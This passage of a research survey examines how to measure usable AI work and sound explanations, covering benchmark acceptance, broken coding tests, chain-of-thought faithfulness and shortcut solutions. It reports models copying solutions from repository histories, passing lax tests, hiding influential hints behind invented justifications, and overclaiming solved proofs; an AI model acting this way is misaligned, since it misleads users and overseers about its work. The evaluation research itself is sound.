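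Some of the formatting problems were easy to fix. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced had black squares in them. A prompt telling the model to check its pages as images eliminated the squares, and a wider set of changes that included this prompt raised its win rate by five points. This supports METR's view that a low acceptance rate on a single attempt does not necessarily reflect a fixed limit.

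A model's work can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts preferred the model's version, and the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's. If a model lost 60 of 100 comparisons and its losses followed this pattern, about 17 of the losing products would be unfit for use. Some winning products may also be unfit, since the professional's version could have been poor too.

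*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures acceptance more directly, using 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the professional's, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards.

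The evaluators' written reasons fell into four overlapping categories. Of the models' deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. A corrupted file is an invalid output even in the weaker sense, so part of this failure rate doesn't depend on the evaluators' taste.

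When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% by the next update, which Clark (2026) dates to July 2026 in *Import AI 464*. The latest scores from Anthropic are 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the July results, also describes stronger supporting software, including a second agent that criticises the work until the first one fixes it.

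The same update describes a failed project that looked good. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this kind of inspection and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

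In late 2025, the best models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks and almost none of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Much of the difference probably comes from the work itself. GDPval gives the model complete instructions and mostly asks for documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index includes more visual and audio work, and its projects took people 28.9 hours on average. GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length and left it to work out the missing context. Neither benchmark scores correctness separately, so we can't use either to estimate what share of correct work a client would refuse. The METR studies are much better evidence for that figure.

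### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail work that does what the task asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the task description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails every test. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the task described. One such problem came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description given to the model covered only one. Models often fixed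 that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The benchmark's total share of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, which looks doubtful given OpenAI's result. It checked the assumption on 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found good work on only one problem, though the changes were not a random sample. The studies also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would fail working code, while METR's maintainers could refuse working code for its style, so a maintainer may still refuse a change that failed only because of a faulty test.

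Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning trace for one of them, the model correctly recalled which software release had introduced an option that the tests required but the problem did not explicitly mention.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had vague or misleading instructions. The engineers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of all tasks, was that the tests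 checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

The best pass rate on these tasks had risen to 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones. Models may have passed lax tests, guessed unstated requirements or found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

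### From a pass rate to usable work

To estimate usable work from a pass rate, an evaluator needs to know what share of the passing work people would accept, and what share of the failing work. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks. If maintainers would accept half of the passing changes and one in 27 of the failing ones, about 31 are usable. If the tests are so strict that a quarter of the failing changes are acceptable, the total rises to 40 with the same pass rate. Reviewing random samples of both passes and failures would provide estimates of these shares for a particular kind of work.

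Acceptance still isn't the same as usefulness, because people can repair or redo work that isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if necessary. The tasks took 404 minutes on average without AI, and a review took 109. The expected time falls to about 360 minutes with GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39.0%, but rises to about 464 with GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%. Trying the model first saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 27% of tasks.

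This estimate is pessimistic where a flawed product needs only a small repair, as with the 26-minute fixes in METR's 2025 study, and optimistic where a reviewer might miss a serious mistake, because it leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors. Measuring actual work avoids some of this guesswork but has its own problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents new data suggesting that recent models speed developers up, whereas early-2025 models had slowed experienced developers down. METR now considers the trial method unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

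## What makes an explanation good, and can it be measured?

Readers can't try out an explanation the way maintainers can run a program or clients can open the files they paid for. People may also mean different qualities when they call an explanation good, and a text can have some of these qualities without the others.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is a prime number (one with no divisors except 1 and itself) and why. The right answer is no, and a good explanation is that 91 = 7 × 13. Each explanation in the table comes with the right answer but has exactly one fault.

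| Fault | Explanation | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound | "It ends in 1, and no number ending in 1 is prime." | 11 and 31 are prime. |
| Incomplete | "It has a divisor other than 1 and itself." | The reader still has to find the divisor. |
| Unclear | "The successor of six, taken as many times as the predecessor of fourteen, yields it, so it lacks the property." | The reader has to decode it. |
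| Unfaithful | "91 = 7 × 13." | The model said no only because the user mentioned that a professor thought so. |

The unsound explanation is still faithful if the model applied the false rule. The unfaithful explanation has the same wording as the good one, so nobody could find its fault by reading it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a thought experiment. If a convincing explanation accurately describes how a system reached its decision, and we then replace the system with one that decides differently, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

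How complete and clear an explanation is depends on the reader as well as the text. A mathematician will accept "91 = 7 × 13" as an explanation of why 91 is not prime, while a child may first need a definition of a prime. Schuff and colleagues conclude that any rating of an explanation applies only to a particular group of readers.

### Testing for faithfulness

To test faithfulness without looking inside the model, researchers change one thing in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". When the researchers add one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model switches to "to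 take credit". Nothing else in the input has changed, so a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

A fair score also has to cover the cases where the added word made no difference. Suppose an evaluator tries this on 100 questions.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 |
| Answer stayed the same | 8 | 72 |

The explanations mention the word in 15 of the 20 cases where it mattered, or 75%. But a model that mentioned the word every time would score 100% on this measure, whether or not the word had affected its answer. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between influence and mention. With *a* and *b* for the top row of the table and *c* and *d* for the bottom row, the correlation is

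(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

That gives 0.62 here. A model scores 1 if it mentions the word exactly when it matters, and 0 if it always or never mentions it. The two small models in the study started near zero.

In a much larger experiment, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to wrong answers. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed a certain option was right. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the suggested option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text (the sixth only reordered the options). An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning traces and decided whether each presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It found that 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash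 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Those figures depend heavily on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) graded the same traces with software that accepted any phrase referring to the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three LLM judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrase matching and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
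| A professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The largest gap comes from traces that mention the professor but then seem to argue for the answer on other grounds. Phrase matching counts these traces as faithful, but Sonnet does not. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Sonnet's standard is closer to faithfulness as defined here, but there are no human labels to check how accurately Sonnet applied it. A mention may still be enough for someone who only wants to be warned that the hint was there.

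Both sets of scores describe traces, which users may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search was crude, since words such as "source" and "consistent" often have nothing to do with a hint.

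In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B's visible answer did not mention a hint, but many of the visible answers were a single letter, with no explanation that could be unfaithful. The 55.4% is therefore also not a rate of unfaithful explanations.

DeepSeek-R1 gave a clearer example when answering a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters. In its trace, the model wrote that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint indicated D, and in its visible answer the model justified D on the grounds that diabetics produce more dilute urine, with fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. That argument does not appear in the trace. Someone reading only the answer would have seen a plausible medical reason for a wrong option and no mention of the hint.

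Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model sees a question, the first model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts the first model's new answer. For instance, if the first model explains that no number ending in 1 is prime, it should also deny that 31 is prime. The score is the second model's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. In this study, explanations improved the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with human users as well as LLM judges. An explanation might also improve predictions by supplying facts about the subject, so a gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the mention of a cue that changed the answer.

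Larger models may be better at some of these tests. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Young, however, found almost no relationship between size and acknowledging hints. The results are compatible, because a model may be able to find an edit that would change its answer without acknowledging a hint that influenced it.

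### Comparing explanations with a human-written one

The other three qualities are easier to judge from the text. For years, researchers scored explanations automatically by measuring their overlap with a human-written one. Schuff and colleagues argue that such proxy scores mix several qualities and become less informative once developers try to raise them.

Their case study is HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system answers a question from ten Wikipedia articles and picks out the sentences that support its answer. One question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The reference explanation has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. A system answered correctly but picked the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of its sentences were right and it found half of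 the reference, so its overlap score is 0.5. A system that picked the sentence giving the Kalahari's area and an irrelevant one would also get 0.5, although its reader could check the number and would be missing only the link to Ghanzi.

Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The scores for answers matched people's ratings of correctness fairly well, but no explanation score matched any particular human rating. Participants found seven of the real systems more usable than the reference answers and explanations, even though the references overlap perfectly with themselves by definition. Schuff and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of written explanations, in which the best automatic scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.29 and 0.39.

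There is weaker evidence that the scores become less correlated with human ratings over time. In successive 12-month windows, the correlation between HotpotQA's main score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to low or even negative. This would happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the explanations. But there were only ten real systems, with five raters each, so a few unusual systems could have produced the same trend.

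### Grading the text with a rubric

Newer studies ask people or LLM judges to apply written criteria, which can accept good explanations in any wording. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, adapted the rubrics that teachers use for essays. Seven people and six language models answered multiple-choice questions on commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay scoring. They explained their choices, producing about 26,000 explanations, which make up the CUBE dataset. The rubric sorts explanations into three types through a series of yes-or-no questions:

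- A **commentary** gives a choice and a reason. It must be grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent.
- A **justification** adds evidence, which must be plausible.
- An **argument** adds emotional appeals or qualifying language, and its stance must be clear.

Grading stops at the first type whose requirements the explanation does not meet. Two human experts and GPT-4o graded 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o alone graded another 4,140. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the detailed criteria. The researchers designed this agreement measure themselves, with smaller penalties for near misses, so these figures are not comparable with standard agreement statistics.

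The graders judged few explanations to be bad. The bad ones by language models were almost all faulted for wordiness, and those by people mostly for incoherence. In one question, someone tries to make Luke eat sheep's brains by mentioning starving children. An explanation that identified this as an appeal to emotion failed because it repeated details of the meal. Another passed although it said only that the reason given was subjective and unrelated to Luke's tastes or any benefits. The failed explanation would teach a student of logical fallacies more, because it identified the fallacy.

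The researchers left clarity out of the rubric because they considered it too vague, and faithfulness because it concerns a model's internal workings. They acknowledge that the rubric doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning. Its results are therefore much better evidence of how well an explanation is presented than of whether its reasoning is sound.

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, had raters judge every quality, even if an explanation had already failed on another. The dataset has 3,500 explanations for commonsense questions. From a pool of 28 crowdworkers, five rated each explanation on eight criteria:

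- which answer it supports
- its overall quality, from one to five stars
- whether it is well written
- whether it is relevant
- whether its facts are true
- how much new information it gives
- whether it contains unnecessary information
- whether it shows how the possible answers differ

The majority verdict of three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.89 with the verdict of all five. That overstates their agreement somewhat, because the three are among the five. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the human majority. The highest correlation for any model was 0.93 on whether the explanation distinguished the answers, but only 0.54 on whether it included unnecessary information. Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters entirely.

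They also treat an explanation that supports a different answer from the one the model chose as a sign of unfaithfulness. This test would flag the model that chose "fuel" but explained why "energy" was right. It would not flag DeepSeek-R1's catheter explanation, because that explanation supports the answer DeepSeek-R1 chose.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, used six yes-or-no criteria to grade explanations of why a software test had failed. Three inexpensive models explained 12 bugs, working from 93 combinations of evidence such as the code, the failing test and the error message. Software checked that the text read at or below a twelfth-grade level and referred to specific lines or functions at least twice. LLM judges decided the other four criteria, and 12 people with software backgrounds applied the same four to 24 of the explanations.

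| Criterion | Human verdicts that were a pass | Judges' agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Gives a clear chain of causes | 78.1% | 74.3% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 57.9% |

The figures don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges can reliably replace people on every criterion except brevity. A judge that passed every explanation would agree with the human verdicts 91.0%, 78.1%, 90.3% and 58.3% of the time, which is slightly better than the real judges did on average. On two of the criteria, people failed so few explanations that the sample is a poor test of whether the judges can spot a bad one.

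Brevity was the models' main fault in CUBE. In the other two studies, people and LLM judges agreed least on brevity or unnecessary detail.

### From a good score to a useful explanation

Even reliable ratings may not show whether an explanation helps anyone. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful but performed better with another. Ratings are therefore worth checking against what people or programs do with the explanation.

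Porbeck and colleagues did this by asking the models to repair the bugs with and without the explanations. They gave each explanation one point for every criterion it met, then compared the highest-scoring quarter with the lowest. The table shows how often the repaired code passed the test that had failed, for explanations based on three pieces of evidence.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
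|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 89.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 41.7% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 30.6% | 35.2% | 57.8% |

Identifying the problem, its causes and the next steps predicted successful repairs better than readability, code references or brevity did. For DeepSeek and Grok, repairs succeeded less often with a low-scoring explanation than with none, although the results without an explanation come from only 36 attempts per model.

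This doesn't prove that the better explanations caused the better repairs. Bugs are easier both to explain and to fix when they are simple or when the model has more useful evidence about them. The same model also wrote, judged and used each explanation. A stronger experiment would give a model a good and a bad explanation of the same bug, with the same evidence, and then run the project's full set of tests on each repair. Still, this experiment compares the scores with an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text.

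### When the explanation is the product

If the task is to prove something, the explanation is what the user asked for, so its soundness and completeness count towards correctness. For example, "It has a divisor other than 1 and itself" may be an incomplete explanation of a right answer, but it fails as a proof that 91 is not prime because it only restates the claim. A separate quality score then covers only exposition, attribution and clarity. Faithfulness matters much less, since a sound proof establishes its result however the model found it.

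*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) scores proof quality separately from correctness in ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems. A solution counts as correct only if its final answer is right and every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. ProofRank then compares the quality of two models' proofs only on problems that both solved. It measures conciseness by having a model shorten each proof without changing the argument, then dividing the original length by the new one. An LLM judge decides which of two proofs needs less calculation and which is easier to follow. ProofRank also measures how varied a model's proofs are and how well it can use a requested technique.

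GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate model, solving 93.4% of the problems, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and GPT-5.4 the easiest to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. The quality measures correlated with accuracy at only 0.2 to 0.4, except for the ability to use a requested technique, which requires a correct proof. For some of these measures, neither end of the scale is better for every reader, because a novice may need detail that an expert would rather skip.

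When the researchers included incorrect proofs in the comparisons, the five most accurate models scored lower on 18 of 20 ratings. Wrong proofs are often short and simple because they leave out the hard part. A strong instruction to be concise also led models to skip important steps or assert them without proof, which lowered accuracy by a median of 10.9 points.

Missing attribution can be hard to classify as a flaw in quality or in correctness. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, requires models to name known theorems when they apply them, cite each hypothesis where they use it and avoid undeclared outside references. A proof that relies on an unnamed theorem may be sound, but readers can't easily check it. Mathematicians may reasonably treat a missing name as poor exposition if the theorem is familiar, and as a gap in the proof if it isn't.

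Some tests of proofs don't separate clarity from correctness. Under a grading prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the grader must give a single mark from 0 to 7 for correctness, and look for unclear reasoning as well as logical errors and incorrect steps.

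## How often does a right answer come with an unsound explanation?

In early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in mathematics competitions that mark only the final number, but most of them failed when a problem required a written proof. The best models have since closed this gap in competition mathematics, but some right answers to harder science questions are still guesses.

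### Good answers and bad proofs in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose six problems require full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts with olympiad experience graded the proofs for each problem.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average score, 12.6, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3. Seven of the 11 models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. The most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified leap. Some models dismissed a crucial step as trivial, and others checked a pattern on a few small numbers and asserted that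 it held in general.

Success on numerical answers was therefore a poor guide to success on proofs. These scores don't show how often a right answer came with an unsound explanation, because USAMO problems are also harder than those in the numerical contests, and a proof problem has no separate answer to get right. IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of inequality problems, allows a closer comparison because it grades both the answer and the steps of the same solution. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that top models' accuracy on IneqMath dropped substantially once graders checked every step.

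### What changed by 2026

*MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on newly published competition problems, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. The project checks final answers where a problem has one. Judges grade written proofs criterion by criterion, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the benchmark, also titled *MathArena*. On MathArena's test of the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 points out of 42, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%.

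Three language models graded those proofs, and lenient grading could account for some of the rise. Lenient grading is a less likely explanation for the results of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Xiaohongshu says that the contest's organisers received the AI solutions for marking. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that the best AI results a year earlier were 35 out of 42, by Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

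The best models can therefore write a sound proof when a task requires one and someone will check it, but this doesn't show how well they support an answer when only the answer earns credit.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models logic problems in a very small formal language, so that a program could check each line of a proof. Frontier models often had a good overall strategy but carried it out unreliably. They also wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same steps in isolation.

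### Shortcuts on hard science questions

Ren and colleagues studied right answers that models reach by a shortcut. They define a shortcut as something that replaces the step a question is supposed to test, such as guessing a formula instead of deriving it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from olympiad-level collections and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field then labelled 300 of the solutions, one expert per solution, without knowing whether an automatic auditor had flagged them.

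The experts found shortcuts in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 26.5% of the physics solutions and 33.0% of the chemistry solutions. The published counts are 103 solutions with shortcuts and 190 without, so seven of the 300 seem to be missing from the counts. These percentages do not measure the share of right answers with unsound explanations.

To begin with, the researchers deliberately chose a sample rich in shortcuts, so that they would have enough examples to calibrate their software. The sample had 107 solutions that the auditor had flagged and 193 that it had not. A correction for this uses the experts' verdicts on each group. In physics, the auditor flagged about 13% of all solutions. The experts confirmed 53.6% of the flagged ones and found shortcuts in 16.7% of the rest, so the overall rate is about

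0.536 × 13% + 0.167 × 87% = 22%.

The experts also labelled solutions with wrong answers, so the best available figures for right answers alone come from a further experiment with the same three models, in which a panel of LLM judges looked for shortcuts. In mathematics, 52.8% of the solutions had the right answer and 41.8% had the right answer without a shortcut. The judges therefore found shortcuts in 21% of the solutions with right answers.

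| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in the experts' sample | 45.9% | 26.5% | 33.0% |
| Estimate for all solutions, after correction | 37% | 22% | 38% |
| Shortcuts among right answers, according to the LLM panel | 21% | 5% | 16% |

The corrected estimates are rough because Ren and colleagues calculated them separately for each model and subject, from small groups of solutions. Applying the same formula to each subject's pooled rates gives about 33% for both mathematics and chemistry.

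The last row depends on a panel of judges that agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and flagged 17% of the clean solutions, and the paper concludes that all its rates are lower bounds. That follows only where shortcuts are common, because with constant error rates the panel would report too many shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%. The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so the figures for right answers could be too high or too low.

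### A shortcut can be sound

Some solutions that count as shortcuts still establish their answers. In the paper's main example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root to estimate their size, about 200,162, then tests nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplies sets of six primes until a product matches. Ren and colleagues object that this replaces the intended number theory with a search. But every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so once the product matches, no other answer is possible. The argument is therefore sound, though a teacher might reasonably withhold credit for the method.

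Other shortcuts leave a gap in the argument. One model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fitted, but never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its solution didn't rule them out. Another model's solution contained a false statement as well as a gap. It stated that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, but the number was 23² × 1867.

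The researchers also told the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest version of the instruction, accuracy in mathematics fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, and the models declined 27.7% of the questions. The share of solutions that were both right and free of shortcuts fell only slightly, from 41.8% to 40.6%. This suggests the models mostly could not have derived the answers they had reached by shortcut. On the easier contest problems, though, one version of the instruction raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes taken shortcuts they didn't need.

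### Most errors don't break the argument

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for false statements instead of shortcuts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from HLE, giving 237 solutions in numbered steps. The paper calls these traces, but they count as explanations here because the models wrote them as complete solutions for a reader.

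Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained at least one false statement. The researchers examined the role of each error. The table shows their counts, with invented examples about whether 91 is prime. The last row is a shortcut, which is not an error under their rules.

| Problem | Example | Is the answer still supported? | Solutions, out of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
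| Repaired or abandoned detour | "7 × 12 = 91. No, that's 84. 7 × 13 = 91." | Yes | 8 |
| False side remark | "91 = 7 × 13. Products of two primes are always odd." | Yes | 7 |
| Harmless slip | "√91 is about 9.2, so I need to try only 2, 3, 5 and 7. 91 = 7 × 13." | Yes | 7 |
| Broken argument | "It ends in 1, and no number ending in 1 is prime." | No | 2 |
| Shortcut | "91 is a well-known number that looks prime but isn't." | No argument given | Not counted |

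In one of the two broken arguments, the model had to say how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a certain quantity. That quantity was a resonance frequency, which goes down. The model answered "down", but reasoned that an amplitude decreases. In the other, the model had to count how many of a system's possible values lie below 14. It argued that two of them were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

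In one of the harmless slips, a derivation used the same wrong factor twice. The factor's square was 1, so it disappeared from the result, but a reader who reused an intermediate line from that solution would be misled.

Professional mathematicians often tolerate flaws of this kind. Scientific American reports that graders in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Most of the 24 solutions would probably meet that standard.

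### Why the two studies differ

In physics, the rate appears to be 26.5% in one study and 1.3% (two of 154) in the other. Most of the difference disappears when both rates are calculated for right answers in an ordinary sample, because the 26.5% then falls to about 5%. The 1.3% is also imprecise because it is based on only two cases. If the true rate were 4.6%, a sample of 154 would still contain two or fewer cases about one time in 40.

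The rest of the difference probably comes from what the studies counted. About 66% of the physics shortcuts identified by the LLM panel were guessed formulas. Yeadon and colleagues count an unsupported claim as an error only if it is false, so an explanation that used a correctly recalled formula without deriving it would pass, though it is incomplete. The physics study also left out questions that needed only factual recall, kept only those with exact answers (to make guessing harder) and told the models to be explicit about every step. These choices gave the models fewer opportunities for shortcuts and more reason to avoid them.

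Neither error count is very reliable. Physicists reviewed 174 of the 237 solutions, and language models reviewed all 237 in a structured debate. The two reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions in question. The reviewers knew the right answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook. When Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 117 solutions with right answers and no shortcut, it flagged a local slip in 53.0% of them. It found nothing wrong with 14.7% of the solutions that did use a shortcut, since a shortcut may contain no false step.

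Both studies suggest that strong models' right answers in physics usually have an argument behind them. The evidence for mathematics and chemistry is much less reassuring. Yeadon and colleagues did not test those subjects, and the panel's figures suggest that about one in five or six right answers in them involved a shortcut.

### Defects in long reasoning traces

Reasoning traces have far more room for error than explanations do. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Nemotron 3 Super attempt each of the 30 problems in the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 64 times. The model gave the right answer, which is always a whole number on the AIME, in 80% of its attempts. A jury of four other language models then listed the defects in all 1,920 traces and rated how serious each defect was.

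| | Traces with a right answer | Traces with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 1,536 | 384 |
| Average defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Average fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| Traces with at least one defect above "neutral" | 505 (33%) | 372 (97%) |

Two-thirds of the traces that reached a right answer had no defect that mattered. The others had about three each, which brought the average to 0.99 per trace. The traces were long, with about 150 steps on average. The average number of fatal defects was 0.17, so at most about 17% of the right-answer traces contained one.

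A "fatal" defect in a trace that ends with the right answer may be a dead end that the model later abandoned, a real error that did not affect the answer, or a mistake by the jury. Wang and colleagues tested whether juries of this kind could locate faulty steps, but did not check the juries' severity ratings against human ones. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how many right answers rested on unsound reasoning. They are better evidence that a trace with no flagged defects usually ends in the right answer. Of the 1,043 traces in which the jury found nothing above "neutral", only 12 had a wrong answer. A flag is much weaker evidence of a wrong answer, because 505 of the 877 flagged traces had the right one.

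### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

Unsound support is more common in some models than in others, so it can affect rankings as well as inflate scores. Among 11 models that Ren and colleagues tested on hard questions, the share of right answers involving a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. Gemini's figure may be too low because Gemini was one of the three judges and could not judge its own work, so its solutions counted as shortcuts only if both other judges agreed.

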